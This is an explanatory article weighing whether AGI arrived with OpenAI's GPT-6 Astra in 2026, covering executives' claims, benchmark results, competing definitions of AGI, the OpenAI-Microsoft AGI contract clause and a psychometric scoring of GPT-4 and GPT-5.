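# Has artificial general intelligence or superintelligence arrived? The evidence as of late 2026

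## The question and the claims made since 2023

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the breadth and level of human mental ability. Definitions differ, and people disagree about whether anyone has built one. Superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all fields of mental work. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, both said that AGI was here, but many researchers disagreed. The dispute is about the large language models that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released since 2023, and the software agents that run on them.

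The term "AGI" predates today's AI systems. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, connects it with a small community of researchers who kept working through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, a low point for the field. Ben Goertzel, one of them, recalls that people thought anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was "a nutcase". His community expected machines to reach the human level and then pass it, since there is no particular reason for that level to be a ceiling. Musser finds that many people now say "AGI" when they mean something superhuman.

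### The systems and the tests

A language model is a program that predicts the next word in a passage. Developers train it on a vast amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. To predict well, it has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training in working through a problem step by step before it answers, so it uses more computation on harder questions. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was an early example.

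An agent is a language model that acts over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. The model receives a goal and a description of where the task stands, and produces an instruction, such as to open a web page or run some code. The harness, which is ordinary software surrounding the model, carries out the instruction and feeds back the result, and this loop repeats until the task ends. The harness also stores notes, because a model on its own keeps nothing from one request to the next.

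In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that for about two years engineers had to write a separate connector for each program an agent was to operate, and agents couldn't use software that lacked a suitable interface. With "computer use", the model works from the screen, keyboard and mouse, as a person does. Brockman's case for AGI relies heavily on this skill.

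A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates strong systems. Saturation does not by itself show that a machine has mastered whatever the test was meant to sample. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning from move to move.

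Capability is what a system can do at least sometimes, under favourable conditions. Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it does what it is capable of. A car that starts nine mornings out of ten is capable of starting, but it will strand a commuter about twice a month. Published AI scores tend to measure capability. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with slightly different prompts, harnesses or computing budgets to get the highest score. A score that a laboratory obtains this way is an upper limit, and ordinary users may get much worse results.

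### Early claims, 2023 to 2024

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described their experiments with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft was by then OpenAI's main investor. The researchers gave the model problems from mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology, and concluded that it could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete form of AGI. They also listed failings, including weak planning and a lack of continual learning, the ability to acquire and keep new knowledge or skills from experience after training has ended.

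Later that year Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig dropped the qualification, arguing in an essay that AGI had already arrived because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still defends the view. In Musser's account, he treats generality and level of ability as separate, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can also do an open-ended range of other tasks. Human brains don't support this well, since people who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language and reasoning are not so clearly separated in language models.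 If he is right, the systems of 2023 counted as AGI only because of their breadth, which implies very little about how well they did any particular task.

The question came up again in December 2024, when OpenAI previewed a reasoning model named o3, whose result on a prominent benchmark led some observers to ask whether the company had reached AGI. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, said it had not. He considered o3 a milestone but said there were still a "fair number" of simple tasks it could not solve (Fortune, 2024). Sceptics have relied on this kind of argument ever since, treating failure at easy tasks as evidence against generality even when the system succeeds at hard ones.

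### The claims of 2026

The first claim of 2026 came from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, in an essay for company founders titled *2026: This is AGI*. The essay says "We are investors" and gives a functional definition of AGI instead of a technical one: "the ability to figure things out". It attributes this ability to knowledge from training on text, reasoning models that can think with that knowledge, and agents that can work for long stretches, trying and correcting until they reach an answer. In its example, an agent looking for a specialist recruit finds job titles a poor guide, searches conference talks and social media instead, and settles on one candidate in 31 minutes. The essay concedes that agents still hallucinate, lose track and confidently pursue wrong paths, and guesses that an agent could then work reliably for about half an hour. Its definition sets no threshold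 for reliability, so these concessions don't contradict the claim, but they do limit what a buyer should conclude from it. Academics also argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI had arrived, based on the breadth of what the models could do.

Huang made his first declaration on 22 March, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Fridman had asked whether an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang replied, "I think it's now," and added that Fridman had said a billion and had not said forever. He was thinking of an application that suddenly succeeds and fades within months. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero per cent. With that reservation, his claim is only that an AI can now produce a short-lived commercial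 hit, which is much less than running a company.

Brockman was more cautious that spring. "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there," he said in remarks that R&D World reported. He expected AGI within a couple of years, in a form that would still be "jagged", meaning superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. At a minimum, he said, it would have to be able to do almost any intellectual task that a person does with a computer.

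OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman's remarks at the press briefing are central to the dispute, and they were less definite than many of the headlines. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He thought people would look back in a few years and place the creation of AGI at about this time, and that "it might be about this model". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he told reporters it was "up to the reader to decide", then gave his own opinion, "I think we're there."

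He also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, he had been vaguer still, saying that perhaps the previous model had crossed most people's threshold, perhaps Astra had, or perhaps the next one would. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

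OpenAI's written materials are more reserved than its president. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as the most intelligent and best aligned in the world, but Business Standard found no formal claim of AGI in it. In an accompanying essay, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that AI can "simulate facets of human behaviour". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* contrasts this line with Huang's confidence. Shortly before, chief executive Sam Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but allowed that it was "sort of" here, or close. The September claim is therefore best read as Brockman's personal judgment. He did not say how Astra met the condition he had set in the spring, and the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows, by OpenAI's own figures.

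Huang, by contrast, wrote on X the following Monday that "AGI has arrived." According to The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, his post congratulated OpenAI, credited the Nvidia hardware OpenAI had used to train Astra, and announced that another 400,000 Nvidia processors would come online.

### Interests and reputations

Both men had a commercial interest in their claims. Information Age put OpenAI's valuation at more than $852 billion and noted that the company was preparing to list its shares. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told the magazine that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Nvidia's interest is more direct. UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI* cites quarterly revenue of $96 billion, $89 billion of it from data centres, and TechSpot headlined its article *Jensen Huang declares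 AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The two companies also depend on each other. Brockman told Stratechery, "We need Nvidia, there's no question about it."

By September, OpenAI had lost one financial motive for claiming AGI. Under its earlier agreement with Microsoft, a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended its revenue-share payments to Microsoft. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a personal newsletter critical of the company, reports that the two firms rewrote the deal on 27 April 2026 so that payments run through 2030 regardless of technical progress. Brockman's words at the briefing therefore did not change what OpenAI owed, which may help explain how casually he used them. The same newsletter notes that OpenAI left GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, out of the launch materials. Readers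 therefore lacked the company's closest measure of ordinary professional work, though the omission proves nothing about Astra.

Critics also have a stake in the answer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for more than two decades that systems of this kind break down outside what they have been trained on, and in 2022 he wrote that making them larger would not solve the core problems. If he conceded in 2026 that AGI had arrived, he would be giving up the position he is best known for. Goertzel and Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field who doubts that current systems qualify, have spent much of their careers on other routes to AGI. These stakes don't settle who is right. Marcus responded to the September claims by saying that they need a clear definition and convincing evidence, which is a fair demand regardless of his stake.

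### What the dispute is about

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: what "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean, what AI systems can do, and how reliably they do it.

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition is stable enough to support a verdict either way. If the test is "smarter than humans", she asks, which humans, at what, and with what tools? Another question of definition came up in the Stratechery interview, where the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously. Brockman replied that the important thing is whether the whole system learns and adapts to its user, and that where the memory is stored, in the model or in a file of notes, is a detail. Two people could accept every test result for Astra and still disagree about whether it meets this requirement.

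Experiments can test what the systems can do. Walsh offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. If he is right, that would count against Astra under any definition that requires a machine to match people at all kinds of tasks. Goertzel, who has used the model, told Musser that it did nothing he could not have done himself, only faster. His remark compares the model with one expert in his own field, so the model could still have a wide range of abilities.

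A single success cannot establish that a model is dependable, so that claim needs another kind of evidence. OpenAI showed reporters a video in which Astra formatted a contract, built a game and booked a tennis court. Axios cautioned the same day that it remained to be seen how well the model would handle advanced real-world tasks without critical errors. Testing this requires giving the model the same jobs many times under ordinary conditions and counting the failures.

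## Definitions of AGI and the verdict each one gives

Neither Huang nor Brockman defined AGI in his September remarks. Marcus, who had asked for a definition, said Astra falls short of the conventional ones anyway, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). Whether he is right depends on the definition. Some definitions require a machine to do most tasks and others every task, and the people it must match range from the typical adult to the top tenth of a profession.

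The term dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in an article on military technology. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can work in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, begin with his definition and eight others. They credit Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, with popularising the term among computer scientists from 2001. Legg contributed to three of the definitions below, which conflict with one another.

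### A measure over every computable environment

The most exact definition is also the least usable. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts and reduced them to one idea: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

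The agent, π, is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, whether a program or a person pressing keys. An environment, μ, returns an observation and a reward after each action. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. E contains every environment whose behaviour a computer could in principle calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The cap stops a huge reward in one environment from outweighing the results in all the others.

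E is infinite, so Legg and Hutter could not give every environment the same weight. They gave simpler environments more weight. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment μ, and each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits. This follows Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58. The weighting rewards agents that, on average, expect the simpler pattern.

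Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, ranks very low on this measure because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked and usually repeats the best one ranks higher. AIXI, an ideal agent that weighs every possible environment and every possible future before it acts, ranks highest.

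Nobody can calculate these scores, because finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run forever, and no general procedure can identify which. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and say they were defining a concept rather than building a test. The ranking of two agents can also change with the computer language used to measure program length. For AGI, a more relevant problem is that Legg and Hutter could not say where people fall on the scale. Because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, they wondered whether people might score no better than some learning algorithms. Without a human score, the formula can rank machines but can't show when one becomes an AGI.

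### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Business Standard points out, this requires both breadth across kinds of work and the ability to work without a person directing each step.

Astra has moved some way towards the second. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, the test of office workflows, more than double Sol's 18.1%. But the charter calls for a comparison with people, and a score of 41.4% would satisfy it only if human workers did worse on the same workflows.

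"Most" is also vague, since one could count jobs, hours or wages. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a proposal by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, that would settle this. An AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, has arrived once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

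Morris and colleagues like the charter's emphasis on what a system does, but they doubt that economic value captures all of intelligence. They note that a capable system may earn nothing for legal or social reasons. They also infer that OpenAI did not mean to include manual labour, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. If manual labour does count, a model that acts only through a computer cannot do a large part of the economy's work. Johnson's more basic objection, in Information Age, is that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the threshold could move without any change in the machine.

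### Levels, and Legg's lower bar

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, which they measure against people who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a machine's English prose only with that of fluent, literate adults. The other axis is generality, which is either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
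|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

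To earn a general rating, a system must reach the required performance on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. It doesn't need to have a body, be conscious or be deployed. Because the threshold is only "most" tasks, a very uneven system can qualify. One that beat 99% of skilled adults at three-fifths of these tasks and failed at the rest would still be rated Competent.

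The grid also shows how far apart the older definitions are. Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI the best match for what most people have meant by AGI. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter two rows higher, at Exceptional. If OpenAI claimed AGI in the Competent sense, it would therefore be claiming much less than its charter describes.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the grid treats breadth as all or nothing, and propose five degrees of it instead. The grid is also hard to apply, because it needs a large, agreed set of tasks with human results for each, and no such set exists. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework that builds on the grid, concludes that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Nobody can yet say whether Astra has reached the level of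 the median skilled adult on most tasks, because performance on most tasks has not been measured.

Legg's own standard is simpler. In the older wording that Morris and colleagues give, AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He has since called this "minimal AGI", to distinguish it from a machine that could also match exceptional human feats. A machine can meet this standard without proving new theorems, since a typical person can't prove them either, but it must not fail at things nearly everyone can do. Astra's mathematics scores therefore hardly matter here, but it matters a great deal whether Walsh is right to bet that an eight-year-old can still do trivial things that Astra can't. Learning matters too, because people typically remember next month what they learned at work today. Brockman and his interviewer disagreed about whether a file of notes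 gives a model the same ability.

### Two demanding tests

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, contains a much stricter definition, and second-hand accounts don't always give it whole. AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it can outperform an employee at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance. It has to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
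- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute's definition uses "every" where the charter's uses "most", so a system that beat the best accountants, translators and programmers but managed only 80% of a probate lawyer's tasks would fail. A system that did everything at ten times the price would also fail. The institute asked its panel of experts how likely a majority of them were to agree one day that such a system exists, so the verdict would ultimately depend on a vote. In that survey, which predates Astra, the median expert expected to wait decades.

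Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, took another approach at the end of 2024 and bet on ten concrete tasks. Marcus published the terms in his newsletter under the title *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Seven of the tasks are things that a competent person or professional could do:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists, without reading about it first
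- do the same with a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing anything
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose into a form that a computer can check

The other three tasks are to produce a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery, each with little or no human involvement. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), success at eight tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Only seven are within reach of ordinary professionals, so a system would need at least one prize-level achievement to pass, and almost every human would fail.

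Some of Astra's results come close to tasks on the list. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video-game task, though its environments are much simpler than commercial games. OpenAI says that Astra converted another model's proof into a checkable form, but the task requires doing this for arbitrary proofs, not just one. An executive at the legal software firm Harvey said that Astra approaches legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does". That remark, which Live Science took from OpenAI's announcement, doesn't show how often the model invents cases. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion thread on a physics forum, quotes Marcus's reaction to the launch. He wanted to see whether Astra could make progress on any of the ten tasks, and knew of no AI that had succeeded at one.

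### GPT-6 Astra against the definitions

At least one outside firm, the consultancy Forrester, has said plainly that Astra qualifies as AGI. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by two Forrester analysts, applies their August 2025 definition of AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. They expected AGI to arrive in four stages, and they judge that Astra has reached the lowest. The table includes their definition.

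| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Untested | Nobody can compute the score, and no score marks the human level |
| OpenAI's charter | Disputed | Brockman thinks AGI is here, but Astra completed 41.4% of office workflows and OpenAI left its test of 44 occupations out of the launch |
| Emerging AGI, in the grid of Morris and colleagues | Met | ChatGPT already had this rating in 2023 |
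| Competent AGI, in the same grid | Untested | No one has compared Astra with skilled adults on most mental tasks |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Disputed | Astra does many ordinary tasks, but sceptics expect it to fail at some easy ones, and people disagree about whether notes count as learning |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Not met | The system must beat top professionals in every non-physical occupation, and Astra's scores on office work are far from that |
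| Eight of the ten Marcus-Brundage tasks | Untested | No judges have put Astra through them, and Marcus knew of no success by any AI |
| Forrester's first stage | Met | By the firm's own scoring, and narrowly |

The "not met" verdict is an inference. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional tasks, but that score doesn't directly compare it with the top tenth of each profession. Astra fails the definition if it falls short in even one occupation, which it almost certainly does.

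Forrester's verdict of "met" is weaker than it appears. Its analysts say that Astra's learning "dies with the run" and that its collaboration is unreliable. Their first stage also requires only that a system work effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the word "general" and falls far short of the charter's "highly autonomous". Their "competent" has little in common with the Competent level of Morris and colleagues, although anyone who read only the headline would think they were the same.

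The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, made a similar comparison on 10 September. It covered many more tests, from Turing's imitation game to driverless cars, and the society began by saying that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the society separates direct evaluations of Astra from results for earlier models, estimates, and abilities with no comparable evidence, and concludes that the published evidence does not yet support the claim. Separating them prevents the common mistake of counting tests that nobody has run as failures.

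The society's figures for Astra agree with other published sources. Its two ARC-AGI-3 scores match those in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and its numbers for computer use and office work match those Business Standard took from OpenAI. For the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, it gives 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. The society also distinguishes Astra from the unreleased OpenAI model behind a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. This distinction matters because a proof by one system does not show that another could have found it.

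Some of its other entries are weaker. For the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, the society cites evidence from earlier GPT models. A successor can reasonably be expected to do as well, but Morris and colleagues had already dismissed the test as too easy because it often measures how readily people are fooled. The society also cites earlier models for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers cannot account for. Developers can't trace in detail how a language model arrives at almost any of its outputs, so every chatbot passes unless the test is read more strictly, and nobody knows how to run the stricter version.

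### Who moved the goalposts

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and calls the term "a constantly moving goalpost". The usual complaint is that critics move it by saying, each time a machine masters something that seemed to require intelligence, that it never did. Musser agrees that researchers used to redraw the boundary after every advance, from chess to chatbots, to keep machines outside it. He adds that the leading laboratories are now trying to erase the boundary.

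It is sometimes fair to demand a new test after a machine passes an old one. People who play excellent chess can usually do many other things well, so chess seemed a fair sign of general ability until Deep Blue showed that a machine could play it mostly by brute-force search. Legg and Hutter compare this kind of problem to defining a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests. Someone could then construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passes them all. By the same reasoning, a critic may replace a test with a better one if a machine passed it without the ability it was meant to detect, but may not change the definition.

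Forrester's analysts accuse Marcus of doing the second. They say he helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, then shifted the debate to his ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The tasks do set a higher standard than that definition, since few well-educated adults win a Nobel Prize. But if the analysts mean that he changed his standard because of Astra, they are wrong, because he and Brundage fixed their terms more than a year and a half before its release. In 2022 Marcus had proposed five tasks, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The list of ten is harder for any machine or person because it adds the three prizes, although a machine without a body benefits from the removal of the kitchen task.

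Other critics have kept to old positions in a disagreement about what intelligence is, which began long before Astra. Chollet has defined intelligence since 2019 as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so skills alone would not convince him that a machine trained on enormous amounts of data is intelligent. Bach similarly told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less. Morris and colleagues would rule out Bach's objection because they judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it.

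OpenAI's charter definition has stood since 2018, but the people who speak for the industry have used lower standards. Huang's example in March was a business that might collapse within months. Fletcher and Khan report that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has speculated that some models have already reached a kind of AGI, and noted that Claude's coding was comparable to that of the company's best engineers. Coding is one skill, so this is evidence of how capable the models are at it, but little evidence of how broad their abilities are. Brockman's change is the easiest to document. He set a minimum in the spring, but by September he had replaced it with a "spiritual concept" with no stated condition.

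The everyday meaning of AGI has nevertheless drifted towards superintelligence, and Agüera y Arcas told Musser that some people who use the term really want to know whether the machine is conscious. If a speaker says "AGI has arrived" and means only that a system has a broad range of abilities, a listener who takes AGI to mean superintelligence will hear a much stronger claim.

### The clause that put a price on the word

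OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used to depend on the definition of AGI. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in return for the use of its technology, but the agreement excluded anything that counted as AGI. Under the original terms, OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached. OpenAI had a reason to want an early finding, because it could then have kept its most valuable system to itself, and for the same reason Microsoft would have wanted the finding delayed or never made.

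Leaked documents later showed that the two companies had agreed that OpenAI could not declare AGI until its technology had generated $100 billion in profit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classes this as a definition based on economic effects rather than capabilities. Because the test measures profit, a mediocre system could pass if it sold well for long enough, while a brilliant one that OpenAI gave away would never pass. Fletcher and Khan also ask how anyone would decide which profits the AI had generated.

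Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later sued it, used the definition to claim in court filings that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI. Had a court agreed, the exclusion would have applied to products Microsoft was already selling, so the argument was useful whether or not anyone believed that GPT-4 matched the human mind.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel did so. OpenAI could therefore no longer end the payments by declaring AGI on its own. But the experts would have to apply a term whose meaning their profession does not agree on, with billions of dollars depending on their answer. Fletcher and Khan suggest that a threshold of this kind can reward delay and vagueness about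 what a system can do, even when the technology stays the same.

Since the amendment of April 2026, the payments no longer depend on any such verdict. They run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in the wording Tech Trenches quotes.

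## Scoring AI against the range of human mental abilities

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people, but a tester also needs a list of the things people can do. In *A Definition of AGI*, from October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors took such a list from psychology. They divided the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult into ten abilities, described tests for each, and scored two OpenAI models on a scale where 100% would mean AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

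### Ten abilities, ten points each

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. For more than a century, researchers have given people large sets of mental tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. Someone with a large vocabulary usually reads well too, but may be only average at rotating shapes in the mind. A statistical method called factor analysis uses these patterns to group the tests. The theory combines many such studies into a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests given one-on-one have moved towards this scheme since the late 1990s.

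Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory and made each worth 10% of the total.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to proofreading long documents | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
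| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning, working out what others believe | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing stored knowledge quickly and without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding, creating and reasoning about images and video | 0% | 4% |
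| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability breaks down into smaller ones worth a few points, and a model usually earns the points by clearing a threshold. In science, a model earns one point for a top mark in one of the American exams that school pupils take for university credit, and another for a top mark in a second science, but a third science adds nothing. Induction, or working out the rule behind a pattern, is worth four points and is tested with private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver finds the missing piece of a pattern. A model takes the puzzles once in words and once in pictures, each time getting one point if it is above the human median or two if it reaches the 90th percentile. GPT-5 got two of the four points.

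Because of these thresholds, GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it has 57% of a person's intelligence. Not every graduate would score 100% either. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full score represents someone who has mastered every area they test, and the mathematics section includes competition problems. They also expect people to do much of the grading, so two careful graders could give the same model different totals.

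### A jagged profile

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of those points, and sight and hearing account for another 10. The version of GPT-4 tested had neither sight nor hearing.

GPT-5's profile is still jagged, as Brockman expected even AGI to be. It got full marks in mathematics but no points for adaptation, which the testers measure with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In that test, the player has to infer the rule for sorting cards from feedback of "right" or "wrong", and notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 transcribed speech well but got no points for judging music, where one sample question is which of two notes is higher. It also got no points for visual reasoning, which includes deciding which flat pattern folds into a given cube.

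Such combinations are unusual in people because human abilities tend to go together. If a colleague can do calculus, it is reasonable to trust her with a simple sorting task. The same inference is unsafe with a language model, whose strengths lie mostly where it had vast amounts of training data. Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?*, a post from early 2026, that the models of that time could do programming jobs that take an expert several hours, but were worse than almost anyone at organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

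These scores are now a year old, and nobody seems to have replaced them. The framework's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and no score for GPT-6 Astra or any other 2026 model has turned up elsewhere. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) still relied on the 2025 table in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a September paper on how AI use might affect human thinking. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so Astra's results in advanced mathematics could not raise its total above GPT-5's. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, a later model, would do better than GPT-5 with a harness, especially on memory, but he doubted that it would reach 100%.

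### The zero for storing memories

To test memory storage, the tester gives a model something to remember, then asks about it in a new session after the model has gone through 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. The material includes a phone number, a limerick, a 3,000-word story, the names of some cartoon aliens, an invented cipher and a user's preference for the Oxford comma. The tester turns off internet search and other external tools. GPT-4 and GPT-5 got no points for linking new facts together, recalling the gist of a story or film, or reproducing something exactly.

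A language model on its own scores zero because conversation does not change the internal numbers set during training, and a new session starts without the text of the last one. A larger model of the same design would also score zero, because it would still have no way to keep information between sessions.

Users often don't notice this weakness, because other parts of the system can make up for it. Developers have made context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, long enough to hold whole codebases. A model with a project's full history in its window can answer questions as if it remembered the project. Retrieval tools can also compensate by searching a collection of documents and pasting the relevant passages into the window, which also reduces the model's tendency to make things up.

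Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because a strength in one ability hides a weakness in another. Long windows are expensive to run, and too much text can overload the model's attention. They are also too small for jobs that build up context over days or weeks. A retrieval tool can supply a fact only if someone recorded it and the search finds it, whereas a person who has worked with a client for a year knows without looking it up that the client hates phone calls.

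### Is continual learning necessary?

The argument for requiring continual learning is that many of the tasks a general system must handle depend on facts that don't exist until the work is under way, such as what a customer agreed to on Tuesday or why last month's repair failed. Training data can't contain these facts. A system that can't retain them starts each day without what it learned the day before, however well it reasons, and never improves with practice. Because it also can't gain any skill it lacked when its training ended, the missing ability limits it more than a zero score on one ability suggests.

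Cases of amnesia test this argument. After surgery for severe epilepsy in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts or events. He could still hold a conversation, and he scored above average on intelligence tests. Few people would say he had lost his general intelligence, and if he hadn't, general intelligence doesn't require continual learning.

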